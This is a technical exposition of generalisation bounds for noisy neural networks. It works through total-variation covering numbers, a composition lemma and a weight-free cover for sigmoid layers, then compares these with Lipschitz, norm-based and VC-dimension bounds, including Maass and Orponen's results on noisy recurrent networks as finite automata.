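The cover sizes multiply, so their logarithms add. *Geometric Stability and Sample Complexity for Compositional Function Priors* (2026) builds a cover the same way for compositions whose inner function is a linear map plus a correction. It assumes the functions are smooth, which gives both the Lipschitz constant and a single bounded region containing every possible input to the outer function.

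A larger L requires a finer cover of F, as Fathollah Pour notes. Suppose the inner class may contribute an error of 0.05. With L = 1, ten slopes are enough to cover the functions wx. With L = 100, the radius must be 0.0005, which takes 1,000 slopes. In this example the logarithm of the cover's size grows only like ln L, so a moderately large L is tolerable.

However, L may be very large or may not exist. The sigmoid function has a slope of at most 1/4, but a sigmoid neuron with an incoming weight of 400 can have a slope of 100. If the class puts no limit on the weights, no single L works for every function in it. The constants of successive layers also multiply. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani add that Lipschitz classes are hard to combine with other classes. A network with small weights followed by a layer with unlimited weights is not Lipschitz, and the rule gives no bound for it even if each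 part has a small covering number.

Keeping L small can also reduce accuracy. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports that a transformer with 145 million parameters, held to a Lipschitz constant below 10, reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching an ordinary baseline's 39.4% required an upper bound of 10^264 on the constant. The network's true constant may be far smaller, since these upper bounds are often loose. But a proof has to use the known bound, and in a formula like d ln(L/ε), where d is the number of parameters, 10^264 adds 608 for every parameter.

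### From distance to overlap

Adding noise makes it possible to leave h unrestricted. Without noise, h can map the inner outputs 0.0005 and 0.001 to any two values, however far apart. With Gaussian noise of scale 0.1 added to each output, h receives a draw from one of two nearly identical Gaussian distributions, and no function can reliably identify which one from that draw.

The first section's bound on total variation distance measures this overlap. For two Gaussians of noise scale σ with means a distance D apart,

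TV ≤ D/(2σ).

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani derive the bound on the total variation (TV) distance from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence an average draw from one distribution gives against the other. For these Gaussians, the KL divergence equals D²/(2σ²). By Pinsker's inequality, the TV distance is at most √(KL/2), which is D/(2σ).

The exact distance is 2Φ(D/(2σ)) − 1. When D equals σ, this is 0.38 and the bound is 0.5. When D is 2σ, the exact value is 0.68, but the bound is 1, the maximum possible distance. For small D the distance is about 0.399D/σ, as *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) also states for unit variance, so the bound is about 25% too large. *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians* (2025) quotes a one-dimensional bound that also allows different variances and reduces to D/(2σ) when they are equal.

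The inequality has the same form in any number of dimensions, because the two Gaussians differ only along the line that joins their means. But the distance D depends on the number of neurons. If each of 250 neurons is off by 0.001, then D = 0.001 × √250, or about 0.016.

If f̂ is within ε of f on an input, then f̂ plus noise is within TV distance ε/(2σ) of f plus noise. Adding noise to each function in an ordinary cover of radius ε therefore gives a TV cover of the noisy class with the same size and radius ε/(2σ). For a TV error of 0.05, the ordinary cover needs radius 0.1σ.

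In a network with noise in several places, the inner output is already random before the next noise is added, and it need not be Gaussian. The Wasserstein distance can be used to compare such outputs. If two random outputs are within Wasserstein distance ε, one can pair their values so that paired values are at most ε apart on average. Adding Gaussian noise replaces each value with a Gaussian centred there, and the TV distance between two paired Gaussians is at most the distance between their centres divided by 2σ. The noisy outputs are mixtures of these Gaussians, and the TV distance between the mixtures is at most the average over the pairs, which is at most ε/(2σ). Adding noise therefore turns a Wasserstein cover into a TV cover. Ordinary covers are a special case, since the Wasserstein distance between two fixed points is just the distance between them.

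### Through any later function

The data processing inequality says that applying the same function to two random quantities cannot increase their TV distance:

TV(h(X), h(Y)) ≤ TV(X, Y).

Any event about h(X), such as "h(X) is greater than 7", is also an event about X, namely that X is one of the inputs that h maps above 7. TV distance is the largest difference in probability over all events, and applying h can only reduce the choice of events, so it cannot increase the distance. The inequality also holds if h adds random noise, and h can have any slope or even be discontinuous.

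With slopes 0.001 and 0.002 at x = 0.5, as before, the inner outputs differ by 0.0005. After adding noise of scale 0.1, the TV distance between their distributions is at most 0.0025. That bound still holds after applying the function 1/y, although without noise the two results differ by 1,000.

The composition lemma, Lemma 18 of the 2022 paper, follows in two steps. Start with any h(f(x)), where f now includes the noise. Replace f by the nearest member f̂ of a TV cover with radius ε. By the data processing inequality, h(f(x)) and h(f̂(x)) are at most ε apart. Then replace h by a function ĥ that stays within ε′ of h on the outputs of f̂. The total error is at most ε + ε′, and

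N(ε + ε′, H∘F, m) ≤ N₁ · N(ε′, H, mN₁),

where all the covering numbers are now TV covering numbers and N₁ is that of F at radius ε. This has the same form as the bound for finite-valued outputs, with an extra error ε that h cannot amplify. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani restate the lemma in their 2023 paper and note that ordinary covers have no such property.

The difference from the Lipschitz rule grows with the number of classes. For example, three classes might each have a cover of 100 functions with an error of 0.01, where the cover sizes do not depend on the number of inputs. With TV covers, the composition of the three classes has a cover of a million functions and a TV error of 0.03. With ordinary covers and Lipschitz constants of 10, the cover is the same size, but the error is 0.01 × 100 + 0.01 × 10 + 0.01 = 1.11.

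### Covering the outer class for random inputs

The lemma requires a stronger kind of cover for H than for F. The inputs to F are fixed data points, so an ordinary cover of F plus noise is enough. The inputs to H are random because noise has been added to F's outputs. If ĥ matches h at the m noise-free inner outputs, the two functions could still differ everywhere else, which is where the noisy inputs land. The cover of H therefore has to match the distribution of h's outputs for each random input that h might receive.

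Hard thresholds show how noise on the input makes this possible. Thresholds at t and t′ give different outputs only when the input falls between t and t′. If inputs can be arbitrary, one can fall in that interval however narrow it is, so no finite set of thresholds can approximate them all. But an input with Gaussian noise of scale σ falls there with probability at most 0.4|t − t′|/σ, since the Gaussian density is at most 0.4/σ. At σ = 0.1, a grid of 40 thresholds therefore covers all thresholds between 0 and 1 to within a TV error of 0.05.

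Real-valued outputs also need noise added to them. For example, a function that always outputs 0.5 and one that always outputs 0.5001 have output distributions at TV distance 1, however noisy the input is. A TV cover of the constant functions with values between 0 and 1 therefore has to be infinite. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani note that a sigmoid layer without noise has the same problem.

The conversion is simple if H already has an ordinary cover whose members stay within ε of its functions at every input. When h and its nearest ĥ receive the same random input, their outputs differ by at most ε, so the Wasserstein distance between the output distributions is also at most ε. Adding noise to the outputs then bounds their TV distance by ε/(2σ). The only such cover that Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani knew of for real-valued networks depends on the size of the weights, so using it would reintroduce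 the Lipschitz assumption. They therefore construct a different cover for a single noisy sigmoid layer, which allows weights of any size.

### Averaging only at the end

The last step goes from distributions back to an ordinary deterministic function by taking the expected output. If two output distributions are at TV distance τ, they share a part with total probability 1 − τ. This part contributes equally to both expected outputs, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If all outputs lie between 0 and 1, the remaining probability τ can make the expected outputs differ by at most τ. A TV cover therefore gives an ordinary cover of the expected outputs, as the first section stated.

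Adding noise between two function classes works only if the outputs are bounded. For example, when wx is composed with 1/y, adding noise to wx gives a finite total variation cover. But the noisy value is close to zero with enough probability that the average of its reciprocal does not exist, so there is no expected-output network to cover.

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani carry full distributions through the network and take the expectation once, instead of averaging after every layer and working with deterministic functions throughout. Averaging a layer's noisy output removes the noise, as noted earlier, so all the counterexamples would return.

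Averages taken a step later do not vanish in this way, but using them is still worse than carrying the distributions. Suppose noise enters before each function, each function has values between 0 and 1, and only its average output goes on to the next. As the first section showed, such an average has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.4/σ. These constants multiply across functions, as in the Lipschitz approach, whereas the composition lemma adds the errors. At σ = 0.01, the constant is at most 40 for one function and 64,000 for three in a row.

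### A grid of slopes

The whole argument fits into one small example. Take f(x) = wx with w and x between 0 and 1, add Gaussian noise of scale σ, and apply any fixed function h with values between 0 and 1. The expected output is

g_w(x) = E[h(wx + σz)],

where z is standard normal noise. We want a finite set of slopes such that every g_w is within 0.05 of one of the corresponding functions, at every input.

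The inner outputs for two slopes w and ŵ differ by at most |w − ŵ|. With the noise added, the total variation distance between their distributions is at most |w − ŵ|/(2σ). Applying h cannot increase this distance, and the expected final outputs differ by no more than this distance. They therefore differ by at most 0.05 when |w − ŵ| ≤ 0.1σ. A grid of 5/σ slopes spaced 0.2σ apart has a slope ŵ within 0.1σ of every w.

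| Noise scale σ | Allowed error in w | Slopes in the grid | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 50 | 3.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 5,000 | 8.5 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹³ | 5 × 10¹² | 29.2 |

As with the smoothed thresholds, reducing the noise a hundredfold adds only 4.6 to the logarithm.

The grid does not depend on h, so it works even for the function that is 1 where sin(1/y) ≥ 0, which gave a class of infinite VC dimension without noise. The settings are the same as in the first section, with 10,000 examples, 99% confidence, a ramp-loss threshold γ of 0.1 and a function cover of radius 0.001. The finer radius raises the number of slopes to 2,500 at σ = 0.1 and 250,000 at σ = 0.001. The generalisation gap is then at most 0.15 at σ = 0.1 and 0.17 at σ = 0.001, whereas the noise-free class has no useful bound at any sample size. Noise brought no such benefit for a single threshold.

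These numbers limit only the generalisation gap, so the error itself can still be large. Near y = 0 the sine function changes sign many times within a distance of σ, so its average over the noise is close to 1/2. Subtracting 1/2 gives a score close to zero and a ramp loss close to 1. The noise removes the fine patterns that would let the class fit random labels, but it would also remove them if the true labels followed such a pattern.

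If h can vary too, we multiply the number of functions in its cover by the number in the inner class's cover. With hard thresholds between 0 and 1 as the outer class and σ = 0.1, the 50 slopes and 40 thresholds give 2,000 combinations. The error is at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1.

In their 2023 paper on recurrent networks, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani observe that σ can be smaller than a computer's numerical precision, so that the noise changes nothing in practice, while the bound grows only logarithmically as σ shrinks. But a computer's numbers take finitely many values, so its inner outputs are already of the safe, finite-valued kind. A slope w stored in 32 bits has at most 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, and listing them all covers the composition exactly for any fixed h, without noise. The grid of 5/σ slopes is larger than that list once σ falls below about 10⁻⁹, so in this example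 weaker noise gives a worse bound than counting the stored values.

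## A covering-number bound for deep noisy sigmoid networks

Applying the composition lemma to a deep network requires a cover of each later layer that works for every random input the layer could receive. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2022, Theorem 25) construct such a cover for one sigmoid layer, with no limit on the size of its weights.

The layer has d inputs and p neurons, with Gaussian noise of scale σ on both its inputs and its outputs. Before the noise, every input lies between −1 and 1, as the outputs of an earlier sigmoid layer do. For a TV error of ε, the cover has at most

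[30 d^(5/2) · √(ln((5d − εσ)/(εσ))) · ln(5d/(εσ)) / (ε^(3/2) σ²)]^(p(d+1))

members. The expression in square brackets is roughly the number of values that the cover allows for each weight. The exponent is the number of weights, pd, plus one for each neuron.

### One neuron with an unlimited weight

Take a neuron φ(vz) with a single weight v, where φ is the sigmoid and z is an input between −1 and 1 plus noise of scale 0.1. The weight can be any real number, so an evenly spaced grid covering all possible weights would need infinitely many points. But once the weight is large enough, increasing it further hardly changes the distribution of the output.

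The sigmoid is within 0.01 of 0 or 1 when its argument is beyond ±4.6. With a weight of v = 1,000, this happens whenever the noisy input z is more than 0.0046 from zero. A larger weight keeps the output on the same side of 1/2 and moves it closer to 0 or 1. Replacing any weight above 1,000 with 1,000 therefore changes the output by at most 0.01, except when z is within 0.0046 of zero. That happens in at most 3.7% of draws, so the average change is below 0.05.

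For weights between −1,000 and 1,000, a grid with steps of 0.2 is fine enough. Each weight is at most 0.1 from the nearest grid value, the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, and the average size of z is at most 1.08, so rounding a weight to the grid changes the sigmoid's output by at most 0.027 on average. About 10,000 weights can thus represent all the real numbers.

Noise on the input is essential here. Without it, an input of 10⁻⁶ gives an output of 0.50025 with a weight of 1,000 and 0.99995 with a weight of 10⁷.

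The Wasserstein distance is at most the average change in the output, so after noise is added to the output, the TV distance is at most that change divided by 2σ. With σ = 0.1, this bound guarantees a TV error of at most 0.05 if the average change is at most 0.01.

This also shows that, ignoring logarithms, the number of grid values grows like 1/σ³ as σ shrinks. The permitted average change shrinks in proportion to σ, so the steps must shrink too. The cutoff, 1,000 in the example, grows like 1/σ². One factor of 1/σ appears because weaker noise is more likely to leave the input near zero, and the other because the permitted change is smaller.

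Theorem 25 has 1/σ² instead because its proof, in Appendix D, mistakenly divides by the cutoff twice when bounding the probability that the noisy input lands where the neuron's output is near neither extreme. Correcting this gives 1/σ³, which changes only a constant factor in the logarithm of the cover's size. That logarithm still grows like ln(1/σ).

### From one neuron to a layer

The full proof begins by simplifying the distribution of the noisy input. It draws many samples of the input before noise and centres a Gaussian of scale σ on each one. With enough samples, the mixture of these Gaussians is arbitrarily close to the distribution of the noisy input. The proof then divides the input range into small cubes and moves each Gaussian to the centre of its cube. In one dimension with σ = 0.1, 100 cubes of width 0.02 fill the range from −1 to 1. Each Gaussian then moves by at most 0.01,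 which changes the distribution by at most 0.05 in TV distance.

In 250 dimensions the number of cubes is enormous, but this does not affect the size of the cover, because the cover lists weights, not input distributions. The proof could also skip this step, since the noisy input is already a mixture of Gaussians, with one for each possible noise-free input. The rest of the proof needs only that such mixtures rarely produce points very far from the origin or inside any given thin slab.

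The next step is to cover the weights. A neuron with d inputs outputs φ(V·z), where V is its weight vector. The output is far from both 0 and 1 only when V·z is small, so z must lie in a slab perpendicular to V, which gets thinner as V gets longer. Beyond a cutoff length, only the direction of V matters, just as all weights above 1,000 were interchangeable in the example. Below the cutoff, the grid has to cover both length and direction. To choose the directions, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani place a grid of points on the surface of a d-dimensional cube and draw a line from the origin through each point. They count the directions as d dimensions and the length as one more, which gives the exponent d + 1.

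A layer of p neurons uses one vector from this grid for each neuron, so the size of the grid is raised to the power p. The errors of the p neurons add up, and noise on the outputs converts the total from a Wasserstein distance into a TV distance. (The printed proof multiplies the error of one neuron by d where it should multiply by p. This does no harm when a layer has no more outputs than inputs.)

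### Stacking the layers

Theorem 27 combines covers of T layers, each followed by noise, into a cover of the expected-output networks. For a network with K outputs and a cover of radius ε, each layer may contribute a TV error of at most ε/(T√K). By the composition lemma, these errors add up to at most ε/√K. Taking expectations of the K outputs, each with range 1, multiplies this by at most √K, which gives the radius ε. The size of the whole cover is at most the product of the sizes of the layer covers.

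The composition lemma requires the outer class's cover to hold on mN₁ inputs at once, where N₁ is the size of the inner class's cover. The cover of a noisy sigmoid layer holds for all input distributions simultaneously, so the number of inputs does not matter. Without this property, the bound could grow quickly with depth.

The first layer needs separate treatment because its inputs are the data, to which this network adds no noise. An input very close to zero could then distinguish weights of 1,000 and 10⁷, so Theorem 25 does not apply. However, the data are m fixed points, and an ordinary cover is enough for fixed points. Asking whether a sigmoid neuron's output exceeds some threshold amounts to asking on which side of a flat boundary the input lies. A flat boundary can divide m points in only a limited number of ways, however large the weights are. This gives the first layer a cover whose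 size is at most

(eTm√K/(2εσ))^(number of first-layer weights).

The noise after the first layer turns this ordinary cover into a TV cover. In their 2023 paper, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani also add noise to the input. The one-layer cover can then be used for the first layer too, which removes the dependence on m.

The network can also be split at a later point. By Lemma 37, the front part can be any class with a known ordinary cover, followed by noisy sigmoid layers. The front part's outputs must be bounded because the cover of the next layer assumes bounded inputs. For example, the front part could have small weights and a norm-based bound, while the later layers have weights of any size.

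### The formula in plain terms

Corollary 28 inserts both kinds of cover into Theorem 27. Write W₁ for the number of weights in the first layer, W₂ for the number in all later layers and w for the width of the hidden layers. Leaving out constants and logarithms of logarithms, the logarithm of the covering number is at most

W₁ [ln(1/σ) + ln(mT√K/ε)] + W₂ [2 ln(1/σ) + (3/2) ln(T√K/ε) + (5/2) ln w].

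Every weight contributes a few logarithms, and the size of the weights appears nowhere.

The logarithm of 1/σ appears because noise limits what a bounded neuron can transmit. A sigmoid neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and one noisy draw cannot reliably distinguish two values much less than 2σ apart. The neuron therefore has on the order of 1/σ distinguishable levels, about 5 when σ = 0.1 and about 500 when σ = 0.001. Each tenfold reduction in noise lets the neuron transmit about one more decimal digit, so matching the network to within the noise requires specifying each weight to a fixed number of extra digits. The size of the cover is the number of ways to fill in all the digits, so its logarithm is proportional to the number of digits.

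For example, a classifier for 784-pixel images with three hidden layers of 250 neurons and ten outputs has 784 × 250 = 196,000 weights in the first layer and 250 × 250 + 250 × 250 + 250 × 10 = 127,500 in the later layers. According to the formula, cutting σ tenfold requires one more digit for each first-layer weight and two more for each later weight. These 451,000 extra digits increase the logarithm of the covering number by 451,000 × ln 10, or about 1.04 million.

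With 60,000 examples and ε = 0.1, the full formula in Corollary 28 gives these values:

| Noise scale σ | Logarithm of the covering number |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.8 million |
| 0.001 | 10.0 million |
| 10⁻¹² | 19.4 million |

Making the noise a hundred billion times weaker multiplies the bound by only about 2.5. With the proof corrected, each later weight needs three more digits for every tenfold cut in the noise, so each cut raises the bound by 1.33 million instead of 1.04 million. The corrected bound at σ = 0.1 is between 9 and 10 million.

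These numbers are still far too large for 60,000 examples. The single-scale bound on Rademacher complexity contains the term √(2 ln N/m), which is about 16 at σ = 0.1. The error bound is informative only if this term is below 1/2.

### Noise on the final output

The last step of the proof has a gap. Theorem 17, which converts a TV cover into a cover of the expected outputs, applies only to random functions with bounded outputs. Appendix E applies it to a network that ends by adding Gaussian noise, so the outputs are unbounded, and a small TV distance then does not guarantee similar expected values. For example, moving a probability of 0.001 from 0 to 1,000,000 gives a TV distance of 0.001 but changes the expected value by 1,000.

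The theorem still holds because averaging removes the final noise, and without that noise the last layer is bounded. Errors in the earlier layers then change the average output by at most the bound in Theorem 17. The last layer's own error doesn't require TV distance, because the one-layer proof bounds the Wasserstein distance before adding output noise, and the means of two distributions differ by at most their Wasserstein distance. The same cover therefore works, at least for σ up to 1/2.

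The 2023 paper defines its basic noisy network with noise before each layer, so the final output is bounded. Its main theorem also adds noise to the final output, and the same argument removes this noise.

### How the formula compares with older bounds

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani compare Corollary 28 with four bounds for sigmoid networks without noise. The pseudo-dimension bound uses a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. The Lipschitz and norm-based bounds depend on V, the largest sum of absolute weights entering any neuron (the Lipschitz bound leaves out the first layer). The spectral bound depends on each layer's spectral norm, the most its weight matrix can stretch a vector. The table shows the main factors in the logarithm of the covering number.

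| Bound | Size of the weights | Size of the network | Radius ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (Corollary 28) | no dependence | number of weights | ln(1/ε) |
| Pseudo-dimension | no dependence | K × (weights × neurons)² | ln(1/ε) |
| Lipschitz | T ln V | K × number of weights | ln(1/ε) |
| Norm-based | (2V)^(T² + T) | K^(T+1) | (1/ε)^(2T) |
| Spectral | product of squared spectral norms, times a sum over layers | logarithm of the width | 1/ε² |

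The pseudo-dimension bound is the only one of the four that also allows weights of any size, but it grows very quickly with the size of the network. In the example network it exceeds 5 × 10¹⁷, and it applies only to samples of more than about 6 × 10¹⁶ examples. Doubling the width of the hidden layers multiplies this bound by about 31 and the noise bound by about 3.

The norm-based and spectral bounds are not based on the number of weights, which should help with very wide networks, but they multiply the norms of successive layers. With four layers, the norm-based bound contains (2V)²⁰, so doubling V multiplies it by about a million. The product in the spectral bound is 256 if every layer has a spectral norm of 2, and 10⁸ if every layer has a norm of 10. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the spectral bound by 100 and the norm-based bound by 10⁸, but increases the noise bound by only about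 0.9 million, or 11%.

Of the other bounds, the Lipschitz bound comes closest to the noise bound. With V = 10 and the other settings as before, it gives 115 million for the example network, compared with 7.8 million for the noise bound at σ = 0.1. Most of this difference comes from the factor K. The original Lipschitz bound is for a network with one output, and Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani extend it by covering each of the ten outputs separately. With a single output, the Lipschitz bound would be 11.1 million and the noise bound 7.3 million, and the noise bound would be smaller only for σ above about 10⁻⁵.

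The Lipschitz approach can avoid the factor K by using a grid over all the weights at once, which covers the ten outputs together. The noise bound's more fundamental advantage is that it needs no limit on V. All five formulas are upper bounds, so a lower value is a stronger guarantee but does not prove that the noisy networks are less flexible than the noise-free ones.

### Other activation functions and architectures

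Theorem 36, the general version of the one-layer result, holds for any bounded, monotone, Lipschitz activation function, not just the sigmoid. The Lipschitz condition applies only to the activation function, not to the layer as a whole.

The general formula also depends on how quickly the activation function levels off. The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent approach their limits exponentially fast, so this adds only a logarithm to the number of grid values. The arctangent levels off much more slowly, which raises the power of 1/σ in the number of grid values, but the bound still depends on σ only through a logarithm.

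The proof relies on bounded activations in several places, and ReLUs are unbounded. A ReLU neuron never levels off, so weights of 1,000 and 10⁷ give very different outputs on almost every positive input. It also has no fixed number of distinguishable levels, because a network can rescale its signal until the noise is negligible, as described earlier. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani say the extension to ReLU networks is not immediate and leave it for future work. A ReLU clipped at 1 is bounded, monotone and Lipschitz. It is not invertible, and the proof assumes an invertible activation, but the proof only requires a point beyond which the output is nearly constant. Lemma 37 offers another partial solution by allowing ReLUs in the front part of the network if that part has bounded outputs and a known ordinary cover.

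Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani also leave dropout for future work, noting that existing dropout bounds improve on conventional ones only when the noise is substantial. Dropout does not blur values as Gaussian noise does. If a neuron outputs 0.5 in one network and 0.5001 in another, and dropout keeps each output with probability 0.5, the TV distance between the two results is 0.5. This distance is the same however close the two values are, as long as they differ, so a fine ordinary cover does not become a fine TV cover.

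The 2023 extension to recurrent networks keeps the sigmoid and reuses the one-layer cover. Attention, the operation in transformers that mixes information from different positions in a text, would need a different argument. An attention layer outputs weighted averages of linear functions of its inputs, and these averages are unbounded if the linear functions can have arbitrarily large weights.

Recent covering-number bounds for transformers limit the weights instead of adding noise. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* limits the norms of two matrices in each attention head, one that determines how strongly positions attend to each other and one that determines what they pass on. *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* (2026) limits the size of every parameter and calculates, block by block, how much a small change in the parameters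 can change the output. Its transformers include ReLU layers, which the noise bound excludes. The step that turns attention scores into attention weights needs no limit on the scores, because its sensitivity to changes in the scores does not depend on their size. The sensitivity of the other steps does depend on the size of the parameters, so this approach, unlike the noise bound, cannot allow unlimited weights.

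## A capacity bound that does not depend on later layers

The covering-number bound for noisy sigmoid networks grows with the number of weights, so adding or widening a layer raises it. An older theorem, proved in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* (Maass and Orponen, 1998), bounds the VC dimension of a noisy network by a number that does not depend on how many layers follow the first hidden layer. This bound is always finite but usually very large.

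### Noise and reliability

In this model, the state of a network is the list of its neurons' outputs, which lies in a bounded region. At each step the network computes a new state from the old state and the input, and random noise then shifts the new state. The noise may be correlated between neurons and may depend on the state. It must have a probability density that varies continuously with the state the noise produces, except at the borders of finitely many regions. Gaussian noise meets this condition, but dropout on real-valued neurons does not, because it often leaves a neuron's value exactly unchanged.

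The network answers yes or no. Maass and Orponen require it to answer yes with probability at least 1/2 + ρ on every input where yes is correct, and at most 1/2 − ρ on every other input. With ρ = 0.25, each input must get the right answer at least 75% of the time. A perfectly reliable network would have ρ = 1/2, but Gaussian noise makes this impossible when the correct answer is yes for some inputs and no for others, because the noise can move the network's state anywhere.

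The predictor thus labels each input by majority vote over runs, though a single run can differ from that label up to 25% of the time.

Theorem 3.4 in the 1996 conference version gives a finite upper bound on the VC dimension of feedforward sigmoid networks that meet this requirement. Adding, widening or rewiring the layers after the first hidden one does not change the bound, which holds for any real inputs and weights. For networks without noise, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that, among ReLU-type networks with the same number of weights, deeper ones can have a larger VC dimension.

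### What the first layer merges

Suppose the first hidden layer has a single sigmoid neuron, with σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.25. If two inputs give noise-free outputs less than 0.1 apart, the TV distance between the noisy outputs is below 0.1/(2 × 0.1) = 0.5. By the data processing inequality, no later layer can increase this distance. The network's probabilities of outputting yes for the two inputs therefore differ by less than 0.5. Opposite labels would need a difference of at least 0.5, so the two inputs must get the same label.

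Suppose we divide the neuron's range into ten intervals of width 0.1. All inputs that land in the same interval share a label. If the network has one real-valued input, the neuron's output only rises or only falls as the input increases, so it passes through the intervals in order and the label can change at most nine times. Eleven points with alternating labels need ten changes, so the VC dimension is at most 10, however many weights the later layers contain.

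With n neurons in the first hidden layer, the noise-free outputs are a point in an n-dimensional cube. We divide it into K small cubes whose corners are at most 4ρσ apart, so that inputs in the same small cube again share a label. This takes about

K = (√n/(4ρσ))ⁿ

small cubes. The later layers can do no more than pick a label for each one, which they can do in 2^K ways. The first layer's weights decide which input lands in which cube. It does so with flat boundaries, as in the covering-number proof, so the number of assignments of m inputs to cubes grows only like a power of m. To shatter the m inputs, the network needs 2^m labellings, but it has at most 2^K times a power of m. For large enough m this is too few.

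This short argument covers Gaussian noise, while Maass and Orponen's proof, which they describe as quite complex, covers every kind of noise their model allows.

### How large the bound is

The VC bound is K plus a contribution from the first layer's weights. With ρ = 0.25, K takes these values:

| Neurons in the first hidden layer | K at σ = 0.1 | K at σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 225 | about 20,000 |
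| 10 | about 10¹⁵ | about 10²⁵ |
| 250 | about 10⁵⁵⁰ | about 10⁸⁰⁰ |

Maass and Orponen call their explicit bounds "very large". The last row has the same width as the example network in the previous section, for which the logarithm of the covering number was only 7.8 million at σ = 0.1. K also grows much faster as σ shrinks, because it contains (1/σ)ⁿ where the covering-number bound contains ln(1/σ).

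A better proof could lower these numbers, but not enough to make them useful. Suppose each of 250 binary inputs feeds its own first-layer neuron, with weights large enough to bring every output close to 0 or 1. At σ = 0.1, the noise pushes at least one of the 250 outputs past the midpoint in fewer than one run in 10,000. Later layers of unlimited size can then reliably compute any yes-or-no function of the 250 bits by replicating noisy neurons and combining their outputs, a method that Maass and Orponen trace to von Neumann. Such networks shatter all 2²⁵⁰ inputs, so a bound that holds for later layers of every size must be at least 2²⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁷⁵.

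The covering-number bound is smaller because a network with a limited number of weights can compute only a tiny fraction of these functions. The difference is like that between a memory's size in bits and the number of states it can be in. According to *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (2015), a system with Gaussian noise of variance ε has a memory of order log(1/ε). In *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (2012), a memory of M bits corresponds to about 2^M states that remain distinguishable under noise. Unrestricted later layers can give each of those states its own label, so the VC bound depends on the number of states, whereas the covering-number bound depends on the number of digits needed to specify each weight.

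The VC bound is tighter than the covering-number bound when the first hidden layer is very narrow. For the network with one input and one first-layer neuron, a VC dimension of 10 limits the generalisation gap of the majority vote to about 0.30 with 10,000 examples and 99% confidence. If a million weights follow that neuron, the logarithm of the covering number is in the millions, so the covering-number bound is vacuous.

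The reliability requirement also restricts which networks the theorem covers. For a yes-or-no answer, the expected output is the probability of a yes, so ρ acts as a margin around 1/2. The ramp loss penalises a network for each example with a small margin, but Theorem 3.4 excludes the network altogether if any input has a margin below ρ. Repeated runs can check the margin on the training examples, but not on unseen inputs. A smaller ρ admits more networks, but K grows like (1/ρ)ⁿ.

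Finally, the noise has to come after the activation function, where the signal is bounded. Suppose noise of scale 1 enters before the first neuron's activation, and the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to m. With a weight of 10, neighbouring inputs are 10 apart when the noise is added, so the noise rarely makes one look like another. The sigmoid then moves the values closer together, but later layers with large enough weights can separate them again. One first-layer neuron is then enough to shatter any number of points. In *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions*, Maass and Sontag (1999) use similar scaling to make a feedforward circuit reliable under Gaussian noise. They multiply all its weights and thresholds by a large factor, without adding any neurons.

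### Recurrent networks as finite automata

The same reasoning covers a recurrent network that receives its whole input at the start and then runs for many steps, with the first step taking the place of the first hidden layer. Once noise has made two inputs hard to tell apart, further steps cannot separate them. Theorem 3.5 therefore bounds the VC dimension of noisy recurrent sigmoid networks independently of their running time, even if that time differs between inputs. The bound does depend on the number of neurons, because together they make up the state. The later bound by Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani, for inputs that arrive one step at a time, grows with the number of weights and the logarithm of the sequence length.

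In Theorem 3.1, Maass and Orponen prove that a single noisy recurrent network that reads a string one symbol at a time and meets the reliability requirement, for any ρ above zero, can recognise only regular languages, even with more time or more precise weights. A regular language is a set of strings that can be recognised by a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that changes state with each symbol it reads. The set of strings made of some 0s followed by equally many 1s is not regular, because checking them requires counting without limit. A noise-free network can do this by halving a stored value for each 0 and doubling it for each 1. After twenty 0s, however, the stored value is about a millionth of what it was, and even slight noise destroys it.

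Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann (2018) give a very short version of the argument in *On Probabilistic Analog Automata*. The network has one probability distribution over its states after reading a string u and another after reading v. If the TV distance between the two is below 2ρ, it stays below 2ρ whatever symbols follow. The network must then give the same answer to u and v, and to uw and vw for any ending w. An automaton can therefore use one state for both u and v.

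Finitely many such states are enough because the noise makes the set of possible distributions compact, which here means that for any chosen distance, finitely many distributions come within that distance of all the others. With Gaussian noise, every distribution after the first step is a mixture of Gaussians centred inside the bounded region. Moving each centre to the nearest point of a grid and rounding the weights of the mixture leaves a finite list. For a single neuron with σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.25, 20 grid points and weights in multiples of 1/41 are enough, which gives an automaton with at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ states.

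The bound requires noise as well as a bounded region. Maass and Orponen point out that an earlier proof by Casey wrongly assumed that a compact set has room for only finitely many separate regions. Infinitely many separate intervals fit between 0 and 1, such as those from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on. A noise-free network could use each as a different state, but noise blurs the small ones together.

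Maass and Orponen's bound on the number of automaton states depends on the dimension and diameter of the state region, the largest value of the noise density and how sharply that density varies. It does not depend on how far the noise moves a state. For example, noise that sends an output x very close to −x moves it a long way, but a network can undo most of the damage by flipping the sign. More information is lost when noise scatters x over a wider region around its original value, even though x moves less.

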